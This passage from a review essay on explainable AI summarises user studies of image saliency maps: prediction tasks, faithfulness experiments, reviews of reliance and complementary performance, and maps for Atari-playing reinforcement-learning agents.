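In the first task, a classifier separated huskies from wolves largely by the background. In the second, a model sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't distinguish by shape, so participants had to find subtler cues, such as the veins or the leaf edge. For the third, Colin and colleagues chose kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard network often confuses. In the animal tasks, the model misclassified about half the images, so recognising the animal didn't help participants predict the model's answer.

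They measured usefulness by dividing the accuracy of people who had learned with maps by that of people who had learned without them:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P(\text{prediction matches the model, after learning with maps})}{P(\text{prediction matches the model, after learning without maps})}$$

A value of 1 means the maps made no difference. The table gives the values over all three rounds, with an asterisk where the improvement was statistically significant.

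| Explanation during learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

For huskies and wolves, people who had learned with Grad-CAM correctly predicted about 82% of the model's answers, compared with 62% for people without maps. This study provides much stronger evidence than the original wolf and husky experiment because it has a control group and tests whether people can use what they noticed. Maps helped less with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. The best method also varied, with gradient maps doing little for huskies and wolves but ranking among the best for leaves. Scores from the deletion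 test did not predict which maps would help.

Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed for the foxes because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. To test this, they used a program that estimates how similar two image patches look to people. The maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes were more alike, and for the foxes the similarity was high with every method.

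This explanation fits the argument that a saliency map leaves its reader to work out the reason for an output, but three tasks can't establish it. The fox task also differed in the model people had to predict. One rule about the background explains most of what the husky and wolf classifier does, whereas a network that keeps confusing two foxes may not follow any rule short enough for a person to learn from 15 images.

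### How correct a map has to be

Comparing methods can't show how much faithfulness matters to users, because maps from different methods also differ in detail and general appearance. Baer and colleagues therefore varied only faithfulness. They had 200 people predict how an AI would classify curves, with a heatmap marking the part of each curve that supposedly mattered. There was in fact no trained model. The researchers generated random curves, then added a peak to those in class A and a valley to those in class B, so they knew exactly which part determined the class.

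In one group, the highlight covered the peak or valley exactly. In the others, it was shifted sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it lay on the peak or valley. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted another 20 without feedback. They saw the heatmap in the test as well, but couldn't work out the answer from its position without looking at the shape of the curve beneath it. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

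| Highlight on the right part | Correct predictions | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more.

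Baer and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% correctness, below which further errors make little difference. But people with 70% correct heatmaps were already so close to guessing that their accuracy could hardly fall further. In an easier task, accuracy might have kept falling as the heatmaps got worse.

Individual results also varied widely around the averages. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many others did no better than chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got above 75%. Faithful heatmaps therefore made good predictions possible but were far from sufficient. A correct highlight shows which part of the curve to look at, but participants still had to discover that peaks and valleys decided the class.

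The descriptions show that prediction and understanding can be only loosely connected. Of the 23 good predictors who had fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them. In the group with 85% correct heatmaps, 17 people named the right rule, but only eight of them predicted at least 80% of the answers. Short written answers are hard to score, so some of these mismatches may come from the scoring.

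People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to how well they could predict the model. In the group with 55% correct heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the predictions of the group as a whole were close to chance.

Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a 70% correct heatmap is worse than none. The results may also apply less to saliency maps of photographs, because Baer and colleagues deliberately chose abstract curves that participants knew nothing about. In a photograph of a horse, a viewer can easily tell that a highlight just beside the head probably refers to the head, so small errors may do less harm.

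### A review of 68 user studies

Müller's review covers 68 user studies from 52 publications, all of which used real saliency maps of images and measured how well people performed a task. Müller left out studies that only asked people what they thought of the maps.

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared maps with a baseline without maps. Müller counted the kinds of result that each reported:

| Result | Studies | Share of the 47 |
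|---|---|---|
| Some benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| Some null effect (no difference found) | 33 | 70.2% |
| Some cost | 14 | 29.8% |

The percentages add up to 155.3% because one study can appear in several rows. In one medical study, for example, maps made doctors' diagnoses more accurate when the disease was present but led them to report disease in normal images.

These figures don't measure the size of effects, and Müller warns against overinterpreting them. Suppose one study finds that maps raise accuracy by 20 points in every condition, while another finds a one-point gain in one condition and no effect in five others. Each counts as one benefit, so the 55.3% is neither the average improvement nor the chance that a map will help a particular user. A null effect is also ambiguous, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Müller set no minimum for sample size or quality, and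 only 52.9% of all the studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

The review is more informative about which tasks maps help with. In an AI-focused task, participants judge the model, for example by predicting its output or looking for a bias. In an image-focused task, they judge the image with the model's help, for example by naming a bird or deciding whether a scan shows a tumour. Of the 68 studies, 37 used AI-focused tasks, 27 used image-focused tasks and four used both.

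Maps helped more often in AI-focused tasks. The evidence was most consistent for finding faults and biases, although people sometimes misread the maps in these tasks too. Maps also helped people learn which strategy a model used to separate similar classes correctly, as with the leaves. They did not help people understand why a model confused two classes, and results were mixed when people had to work out which features affected the model's performance.

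In image-focused tasks, people rarely did better with maps than without them. When people classified everyday objects, maps showed a benefit only when compared with random guessing or randomly chosen parts of the image. In one of these studies, the labels read "class 1", "class 2" and so on, so participants had only the maps to go by. Maps were no more useful for harder images. They usually did not improve specialists' readings of medical images, and they did not help experts recognise mines in sonar images.

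The clearest exception was teaching. In two studies, people who got maps as feedback while learning to tell similar classes apart later classified images more accurately on their own. In a study of experienced chess players, one kind of map helped them choose moves, while two others led them to choose worse ones. Müller concludes that maps are useful when the difficult part of a task is knowing where to look. This would explain why maps can help a learner who doesn't know which part of a bird to compare, but not someone estimating a person's age, who can see the wrinkles but doesn't know how many years they indicate.

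The two kinds of task also differed in when maps helped. In AI-focused tasks, maps helped mostly when the model was wrong, since a map can show that the model used the wrong part of the image. In image-focused tasks, they helped only when the model was right, because when it was wrong they could direct people to the wrong place or encourage them to accept the wrong output. The failures with foxes and wrong labels are exceptions to the pattern for AI-focused tasks, since the maps didn't help even though the model was wrong.

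Müller also found that saliency maps did worse than other types of explanation, or than extended versions of the maps, in 76% of the 25 studies that made such a comparison. Combining a map with information about what the model had detected in the highlighted area always worked better than the map alone. This supports the idea that readers need to know what the evidence is. However, researchers may have favoured their own inventions, because in about half of the publications the user study was an add-on to a new technical method.

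The division into two kinds of task is the best available guide to when maps help, but it has not been tested as a general rule. Müller drew up the categories after seeing the results, and some of them contain only two or three studies. At least 61.8% of the studies used laypeople, and only one examined the effect of subject-matter expertise. In one of the two studies that considered expertise in AI, experts gained no more from maps than laypeople did when classifying simple images.

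### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Most papers on explainable AI report no test on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI of all kinds, not only saliency maps. They looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the titles and abstracts, which left 253 papers to read. Sixteen were off topic, and 128 of the remaining 237 included a test of their explanations on people.

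A news article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Suh and colleagues work, gives the number as 126, but the paper gives 128. Either number is 0.7% of the 18,254 papers.

The true share is probably higher than 0.7%. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers that matched their phrases and counted all the others as untested. Their list of phrases does not include "user study", so they would have missed a paper whose abstract used only that term. Müller found that papers containing a user study often didn't mention it in the abstract. In an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, one in five had evaluated explanations with users.

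Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would still be only 7%. They also accept that some papers don't need this kind of test, for example when scientists use an explanation to discover a principle that other specialists can check directly. A more robust finding is that 46% of the 237 relevant papers didn't test on people, although their titles or abstracts contained phrases suggesting that they had.

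Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues did find were weak. Thirteen papers didn't say how many people took part, and several relied on two or three specialists. Many only asked participants whether they found the explanation explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one. Questions like these can't show whether people understand the model, since many people who saw the least accurate heatmaps of the curves also believed they understood the AI.

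## Reliance: deciding together with a model

When a model only gives advice, the person has to get the answer right, so being able to predict the model's output is not enough. For example, a doctor looks at a scan, the model's output and its saliency map, then makes the diagnosis. The map helps her if it leads her to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones.

Researchers commonly call reliance appropriate when a person accepts the model's right outputs and rejects its wrong ones. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects that nobody can apply this definition until the outcome is known. It gives the example of two loan applicants with identical details, both of whom the model predicts will repay. If one repays and the other defaults, following the model was appropriate in the first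 case and inappropriate in the second, although the bank could not have told the applicants apart.

They prefer to judge the person's strategy. On this view, reliance is appropriate if she follows the model whenever she can expect it to do better than she would. If she is right 60% of the time and the model 99.999% of the time, she should follow it when in doubt, and doing so isn't a mistake just because the model turns out to be wrong in one case.

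The most demanding standard, which Fok and Weld call complementary performance, requires the person and the model together to do better than either would alone. Two people can both rely on a model appropriately and still get very different results. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery classifies 80% of images correctly without help, Blake classifies 50% correctly, and the model is right only 10% of the time. Both people can tell perfectly when the model is right, so they accept its answer in those cases and otherwise use their own. Avery then gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right and Blake gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Both do better than they or the model would alone, so even a poor model can help someone who can recognise its right answers.

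### When more agreement improves accuracy

Suppose a model decides whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour. Without a map, people accept 70% of its outputs, whether right or wrong. With a map, they accept 80%, again whether right or wrong. There are only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong output gives the right one. The number of correct decisions then depends on the model:

| Outputs the model gets right | Correct decisions without the map | Correct decisions with the map |
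|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 62 | 68 |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 of 100 | 46 | 44 |

Agreement rises by the same amount in every row. What happens to accuracy depends on the decisions that change:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = c\,(m - h)$$

Here $c$ is the share of decisions that change, $m$ is the model's accuracy on those cases, and $h$ is the accuracy the person would have had on them without the map. In the first row, ten decisions change. The model is right on eight of them and the person would have been right on the other two, so accuracy rises by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2), or six percentage points.

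Even in the first row, the map has not helped anyone tell right outputs from wrong ones. People would have done better still by accepting every output, which would have given 80 correct decisions. To beat this model, they must correct more errors than they introduce. Someone who rejects 10% of its right outputs loses eight correct answers, so they must correct at least nine of its 20 errors.

Fok and Weld discuss a group of earlier studies in which explanations made people more accurate. In all of them, the model was much better than the people, and no team did better than the model. The explanations may have improved accuracy simply by persuading people to follow the model.

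The second row shows how an experiment can hide such an effect. Researchers often show equal numbers of right and wrong outputs to study both. A map that raises agreement with right and wrong outputs equally then leaves accuracy unchanged, although it would raise accuracy in a workplace where the model is usually right.

### Everyday objects, dog breeds and altered photographs

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 online participants photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked them whether each label was right. About half the participants saw pictures from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of mostly familiar things. The others saw dogs of 120 breeds.

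One group in each half had only this information. Each other group also saw either a Grad-CAM map, a map from extremal perturbation (a method that searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the target score), an object map, or three similar training photographs from the predicted class. The object map came from a program that marks the most conspicuous object without using the classifier.

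For unaltered photographs, half of them classified correctly, participants accepted these shares of the outputs:

| Additional information | Objects, output right | Objects, output wrong | Dogs, output right | Dogs, output wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Object map | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
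| Similar photographs | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

For dogs, Grad-CAM nearly matched the pattern in the invented example. Agreement rose by 2.7 percentage points when the classifier was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. Extremal perturbation was worse, raising agreement with wrong outputs more than twice as much as agreement with right ones. Most of the differences in the table are small, and each group had only 30 to 35 people.

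Nguyen and colleagues then estimated how often people would decide correctly on the usual mix of easy and hard photographs, and compared the results with those of a program that accepts a label whenever the classifier's confidence is above a fixed threshold. For everyday objects, the program was right 80.8% of the time, people who saw only the confidence score 84.8%, and people who saw heatmaps up to 88.8%. For dogs, the program was right 81.1% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score or any of the heatmaps did worse than that, and only those who saw similar photographs did better, at 82.9%.

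We can't confirm that the apparent joint performance on objects is real, because no group classified the photographs without the model to show how well people would have done alone. The contribution of the saliency maps is also doubtful, because people with the object map, which contained no information about the classifier, still beat the program by at least about six points. Perhaps any map that draws attention to the main object helps a little.

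The difference between objects and dogs is easier to explain. Most people know what a kettle looks like and can correct a classifier that misidentifies one. But few know what separates one breed of mountain dog from another, and they can't learn it from a coloured patch on the dog's body.

In the full experiment, the researchers had slightly altered a third of the photographs to make the classifier fail. Participants didn't know which photographs were adversarial in this way. Judging from the paper's averages, people rejected about 68% of the wrong labels for altered dog photographs when they saw only the confidence score, about 65% with Grad-CAM and about 59% with extremal perturbation. For altered photographs of objects, they did about as well with maps as with the confidence score, or slightly better. So the maps did little to help people catch errors caused by deliberate manipulation,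 and for dogs they probably made those errors harder to catch.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision, using the ImageNet photographs. The five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who saw similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time. These groups are far too small to give reliable percentages, but the results don't suggest that knowing how Grad-CAM works makes its maps more useful for this decision.

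### Convincing maps for wrong answers

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked a similar question in *HIVE*, but hid the names of the predicted classes so that participants could rely less on prior knowledge. Participants judged pictures of birds and everyday objects. In the agreement task, they saw one output with its explanation and said how confident they were that the output was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to pick the correct class. Each of the 19 experiments had about 50 participants.

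The experiments included Grad-CAM and BagNet, a network that adds up the evidence for a class from small regions of the picture. BagNet's heatmap shows these contributions, so there is little doubt that it describes the model. In the agreement task, participants believed these shares of the outputs:

| Explanation | Pictures | Right outputs believed | Wrong outputs believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
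| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Grad-CAM | Objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | Objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

People believed most outputs, whether correct or incorrect. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. However, they had no group without explanations, because without class names such a group would have had nothing to judge by. The experiment therefore can't show that the maps increased belief, since people may lean towards answering "correct" whatever they see. The stronger result is that people's belief in an output was a poor guide to whether it was right. For birds with Grad-CAM, the rates of belief in correct and incorrect outputs differed by only 5.2 percentage points.

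In the distinction task, guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, people picked the correct class 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. The first figure is high, possibly because people picked the map that looked most convincing. If the model's own answer tends to have the most convincing map, this strategy works when the model is right and fails when it is wrong. Another result fits this explanation. When asked which class the model had chosen, people found it 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. So when the model was wrong, people identified its answer about twice as often as they identified the correct one.

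*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which it considers unreliable. The criticism concerns explanations that compare a picture with typical examples, which *HIVE* also covers, but it could also apply to the confidence ratings for heatmaps. It applies less to the distinction task, where each answer is either right or wrong.

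Participants still wanted explanations, even though these had barely helped them recognise errors. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

### Judging age from faces

If people use a saliency map to decide how far to trust an output, a bad map should make them more cautious. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested this with 1,058 people who guessed ages from photographs of faces. Most saw a model's estimate before guessing, and some also saw a map made with integrated gradients, which tended to mark the eyes, mouth and lines on the face.

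Others saw the same estimates with maps that didn't belong to them. One kind came from a second model, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. These maps often marked the background as well as the face. The other kind was random and marked places near the edge of the picture. Because the estimates always came from the same model, any difference between the groups had to come from the maps. The average errors were:

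| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's estimate | 8.4 |
| Estimate and its own map | 8.0 |
| Estimate and the second model's map | 8.5 |
| Estimate and a random map | 8.7 |
| Estimate from an AI called "Pat" | 8.0 |

The model alone was off by 8.5 years. Its estimates helped people, but none of the maps made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Giving the model a name and a picture worked as well as showing a correct map. The researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference of one year, so they could have missed a benefit of a few months.

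Bad maps didn't significantly reduce trust either, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's guesses were to the model's estimates. Asked how clear and reasonable the maps were, participants rated the correct ones 5.4 out of 7 and the random ones 4.7. Some noticed that the maps were wrong, and one called them "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Others saw that the maps missed the face but kept following the estimates because the ages sounded about right.

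That was not a foolish decision, since the estimates were exactly as good as those that came with correct maps, but the participants had no way of knowing this. They would have followed the model just the same if the map had correctly shown that it relied on the background.

With numerical estimates, unlike yes-or-no decisions, a compromise between a person and a model can also be more accurate than either answer. If a participant guesses that a 40-year-old is 50 and the model estimates 34, the midpoint is 42, which is closer than either. People can therefore gain from a model by moving part of the way towards its estimate, without knowing which of them is wrong. This may be why participants gained so much from seeing the model's estimate and little more from an explanation of it.

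### When the model is unsure

A model is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low, so an explanation that persuades people in those cases is especially risky. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) deliberately varied confidence in a task where 659 participants identified handwritten digits with the help of a network. The researchers measured the network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly on each digit with different units switched off at random. Answers divided between "7" and "1" indicated more uncertainty than an answer of "7" every time.

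Participants saw no explanation, similar digits from the training data, a stated reason for the model's answer, or the digit with its important pixels highlighted. The similar digits were the most persuasive and led people to over-rely on the model even when it was wrong. The effect of the highlighted pixels varied with the model's certainty and differed between the digits and a second experiment with written reviews. In both experiments, people relied mainly on the digit or review itself, which is sensible when they can read it without help but leaves less room for any explanation to influence them.

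The result for similar digits is a reason for caution about the success of similar photographs in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. Those photographs helped with familiar objects, where people could see that the predicted class looked different from the object in the picture. With dogs, participants accepted 67% of the wrong labels, because the examples often showed a breed that a layperson can't distinguish from the one in the picture.

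Cau and Spano (2023), in *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, suggest using the model's confidence to decide whether to show an explanation. In their experiment on stock trading, two styles of explanation led to good decisions when the system was certain. The rule is simple to apply, but a result about trading doesn't show that it would work for saliency maps of images. The rule also fails when the model is confident but wrong, and those are the errors people most need help to catch.

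### Whether the person can check the answer

Fok and Weld offer one possible reason for these mixed results. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the output. For example, a model might output that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, the person can only accept that answer or solve the maze herself. If the model also draws the path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking a path is faster than finding one, so the person and the model can do better together even if the model often makes mistakes.

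Most explanations only describe how the model reached its output, which is not enough for a person to check whether the output is right. Fok and Weld compare two texts with highlighted words. In the first, the question is where Einstein was born, and the highlight falls on a sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm, so reading that sentence settles the question. In the second, the question is whether a film review is positive, and the highlighted words praise the special effects. The review goes on to call the film terrible, so the reader has to read all of it anyway.

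A misleading explanation of this kind can be faithful, because the model may have relied on the praise. A map may also show that the model reached a correct output from the wrong evidence. The person may then reject the right answer, and even if she doesn't, she has to solve the problem from the beginning. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. An unfaithful map that happens to point to a tumour would still help a doctor find it, though it would mislead a developer who wanted to know how the model works.

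They support the argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where they judge that the explanation let people verify the model's output, people and model together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, there was no such benefit. In the remaining three, the benefit also appeared when people saw only the model's outputs and confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and knowing the results could have influenced their judgments. Only two of the 29 results concern saliency maps of images, and both come from studies described above. Fok and Weld count the study by Nguyen and colleagues as showing no joint benefit, although people with heatmaps beat the automatic rule on everyday objects. The age experiment suggests a further exception, since people can gain from combining their estimate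 with the model's even when neither can verify the other's.

The argument still helps predict when a saliency map will be useful. A small lesion in a large scan is hard to find but often quick for a radiologist to assess once found, so a map that marks the right spot works like the path through the maze. Age can't be checked this way, because looking at highlighted wrinkles can't confirm that someone is 47. Participants in the age experiment looked at the highlighted areas but couldn't use them to improve their estimates.

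Verification also depends on what the person knows. A layperson who looks at the marked spot in a scan can't tell a lesion from a blood vessel. Using a map for this task therefore requires knowing what disease looks like, but not how the map works.

Even a radiologist can use a saliency map only to confirm a lesion, not to rule one out. Fok and Weld point out that a faulty path doesn't prove that a maze has no exit. Similarly, a map that marks healthy tissue doesn't prove that the scan is free of disease, so the radiologist still has to search the rest. Suppose a full search takes 60 seconds and checking the marked spot takes 5. Of 100 scans, ten contain a lesion, and the map marks eight of them correctly. If she could stop searching after finding one, she would save 55 seconds on each of those eight scans, or 440 seconds in total. But she would spend an extra 5 seconds on each of the other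 92, or 460 seconds. In a screening programme where most people are healthy, the map wouldn't save time, so it would be worth using only if it revealed lesions she would otherwise miss.

Tests with professionals have given mixed results, even in jobs that involve finding things. Müller cites a 2019 study of eye disease by Sayres and colleagues, in which maps helped with some images and did harm with others. Maps could plausibly cause false alarms in medicine, because a map always marks the most influential place, even in a healthy image, and a doctor may take the mark as a sign of disease. One of the medical studies in Müller's review found this pattern.

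The sonar result in the same review fits the argument less well. Looking for mines seems to be a search task, yet maps didn't help the experts. This is only a guess, but they may have found suspicious objects easily and struggled to decide whether an object was a mine or a rock, which a map can't settle. The result does show that "finding something" is too broad a description of the tasks in which maps should help, because the person must also be able to recognise the thing once she sees it.

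### Learning from maps

Teaching with saliency maps avoids much of the problem of reliance. When a learner misnames a butterfly, she gets the correct name and a map of the parts that distinguish the species. She doesn't have to decide whether to believe the output, and the map shows her where to look. Nguyen and colleagues cite work from 2018 that used maps to teach people to distinguish butterflies. The two teaching studies in Müller's review also found a lasting benefit.

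These results are more convincing than a rise in agreement with the model, because the learners took the test without it and so had no output to follow. Unlike someone who sees a single map of a single butterfly, they could also compare many examples and learn what differs at the highlighted places, such as a spot on the wing of one species where another has a stripe.

It is less clear whether people can use what they learn when a model is advising them. Chu and colleagues cite earlier experiments on a different task, in which training people to interpret highlighted evidence did not improve their decisions when they also saw the model's predictions. People may therefore learn to recognise butterflies from saliency maps without getting better at noticing when a classifier misidentifies one.

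## Interaction: acting machines, follow-up questions and corrections

In most of the experiments described so far, people looked at a finished map and made one judgement. Working with a machine can take longer, with the person and the machine responding to each other. For example, someone sharing a corridor with a delivery robot may wonder why it slowed down, step aside, and then wonder why it turned. A common argument is that saliency maps are a poor fit for such situations.

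The computer scientist Tim Miller holds that explanations are contrastive, so a person who asks why the robot slowed down usually has an alternative in mind, such as driving round the obstacle. He also sees explanation as a kind of conversation. According to *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023), his view is that the explainer interactively provides whatever the other person needs to understand the causes of an event.

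People also need the answer while they can still act on it, and they need a way to ask again, object or correct the machine. The maker of a static map chooses its target score beforehand, and the user can't reply to the map. By this argument, static maps work poorly where people and machines interact.

Interviews support the claim that people want to ask questions about explanations. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* reports interviews with 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who already used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of the 26, 24 disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, 23 disliked being unable to ask their own questions, and 21 wanted a dialogue system to respond in real time. Still, all 26 liked that current methods gave them some understanding of deep networks. The dialogue system they wanted did not yet exist, and people can want explanations that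 barely help them, as the participants in *HIVE* did.

A static saliency map cannot respond to the person viewing it, but software can compute another map for a different target score or update the map as the scene changes. This limit is therefore an argument against showing people a single fixed map. It is an argument against attribution methods in general only if new maps would also fail to answer people's questions.

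### Maps for game-playing agents

Machines that act over time are a good test of saliency maps, because each decision affects the next. Many are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and learns to choose actions that lead to more reward.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for agents that play old Atari video games. Their method is a form of occlusion that blurs a small region of the current frame instead of covering it, since a grey square would add edges that were not there. The attribution score of a location is

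$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \big(\pi_a(I) - \pi_a(I'_{ij})\big)^2$$

where $\pi_a(I)$ is the agent's score for action $a$ before softmax, and $I'_{ij}$ is the frame with a blur around row $i$ and column $j$. They blurred around every fifth pixel in each direction, so a frame of 80 by 80 pixels takes 256 blurred copies. A second map shows which regions affect the agent's estimate of its future reward.

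The formula adds up changes over all actions, so it does not show which action a region favours. Suppose an agent scores "up" at 2 and "down" at 1, and blurring the ball changes only the score for "up". The ball's attribution score is 0.5 whether "up" falls to 1 or rises to 3. The ball supports "up" in the first case and counts against it in the second, but the map shows it in the same colour. A person who asks "why up and not down?" can't get the answer from this map, but could get it from a map of the difference between the two action scores.

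Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to revise their account of an agent that plays Pong, a simple form of table tennis. The agent often won with a shot that its opponent could not return. From watching the game, the researchers had thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The maps showed that as the ball approached, little except the agent's own paddle affected its choice, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting a fully predictable opponent by repeating a precise series of moves.

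Alternatively, the ball may leave no mark on the map because the agent has a memory of earlier frames, which already gives it enough information about the ball's path. The method blurs only the current frame. In a separate test, Greydanus and colleagues weakened the memory by 1% at each moment and found that this had the most effect just before the ball reached the paddle, though they call the result preliminary. A map of a single frame can therefore miss evidence from a moment earlier, a problem that ordinary image classifiers don't have.

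The maps were more clearly useful for finding a planted fault. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's most likely move. They trained some agents with these hints and others with random values in the same place. Both kinds played at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The maps showed that the agents trained with real hints depended heavily on the hint pixels, while the others did not.

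They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. At first, 35.5% said the agent without real hints had the more robust strategy. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 58.1% did. As in the original wolf and husky experiment, everyone saw the material twice and there was no control group, so part of the change could come from the second viewing. The hints were also a separate, visible object, the kind of spurious cue that maps reveal best.

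### Checking the stories by changing the game

People often read more into such maps than a planted fault can justify. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of what the agent was doing. They had backed up only three claims with further experiments. Some claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

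Atrey and colleagues recommend stating a claim about a saliency map so that an experiment can refute it. Such a claim has three parts: a certain thing is bright in the map, the agent has therefore learned to recognise it, and this produces a certain behaviour. They tested three such claims in versions of Atari games whose state they could change, for example by moving the bricks. The altered frame is still a normal picture from the game, unlike one with a blurred or grey patch.

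The first claim was that an agent playing Breakout learns to aim at tunnels, which are gaps through the wall of bricks. A ball that gets through can bounce along the top of the wall and score many points. In one frame, the tunnel was bright in the saliency map. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the tunnel remained but the pattern of brightness around it changed, so the claim did not hold for tunnels in general.

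The second concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to choose its route. The researchers held the score fixed, made it count down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the brightness of the score changed in almost the same way each time.

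The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become brighter on the saliency map as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. But over 1,000 frames, an enemy's brightness was only weakly correlated with its distance, with correlations from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. Moving enemies closer or further away also made almost no difference to their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues conclude from these results that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent but can't establish them. That is fair, though the maps themselves may have been correct. If an agent treats a tunnel on the left differently from one on the right, its maps should differ too. In Amidar, the map correctly showed that the score mattered, since changing it made the agent play worse, but it couldn't show how the agent used it. The study covers only one type of agent in two games, so it does not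 refute what Greydanus and colleagues found about their agents.

These tests suit a developer, who can pause a game, move the bricks and run the agent again, but someone standing in a robot's path has to act on the first explanation that comes to mind.

### Maps beside predicted rewards

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether saliency maps help people without AI training understand an agent. In a simple strategy game built for the study, the agent repeatedly had to choose an object to attack, such as a tank, a fort or a town. The 124 participants predicted the target before each of 14 decisions. They then saw the agent's choice and, depending on their group, saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither.

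A reward bar shows how much of one type of reward the agent expects from an action. The agent's overall estimate for action $a$ in situation $s$ is the sum of the estimates for each type of reward $c$:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose attacking a fort has an expected reward of 80 for damage to enemies and −50 for damage to friends, while attacking a tank has 40 and 0. The totals are 30 and 40, so the agent attacks the tank. Someone who asks the contrastive question "Why not attack the fort?" can see directly from the bars that the expected harm to friends outweighed the greater damage to enemies.

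The saliency maps showed which objects affected these estimates. To make them, the software made meaningful changes to the scene, such as removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy, and measured the effect on each bar. With six types of reward, four possible targets and five kinds of change, a single decision could have up to 120 maps. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others, which is far longer than most people have when they work with a machine.

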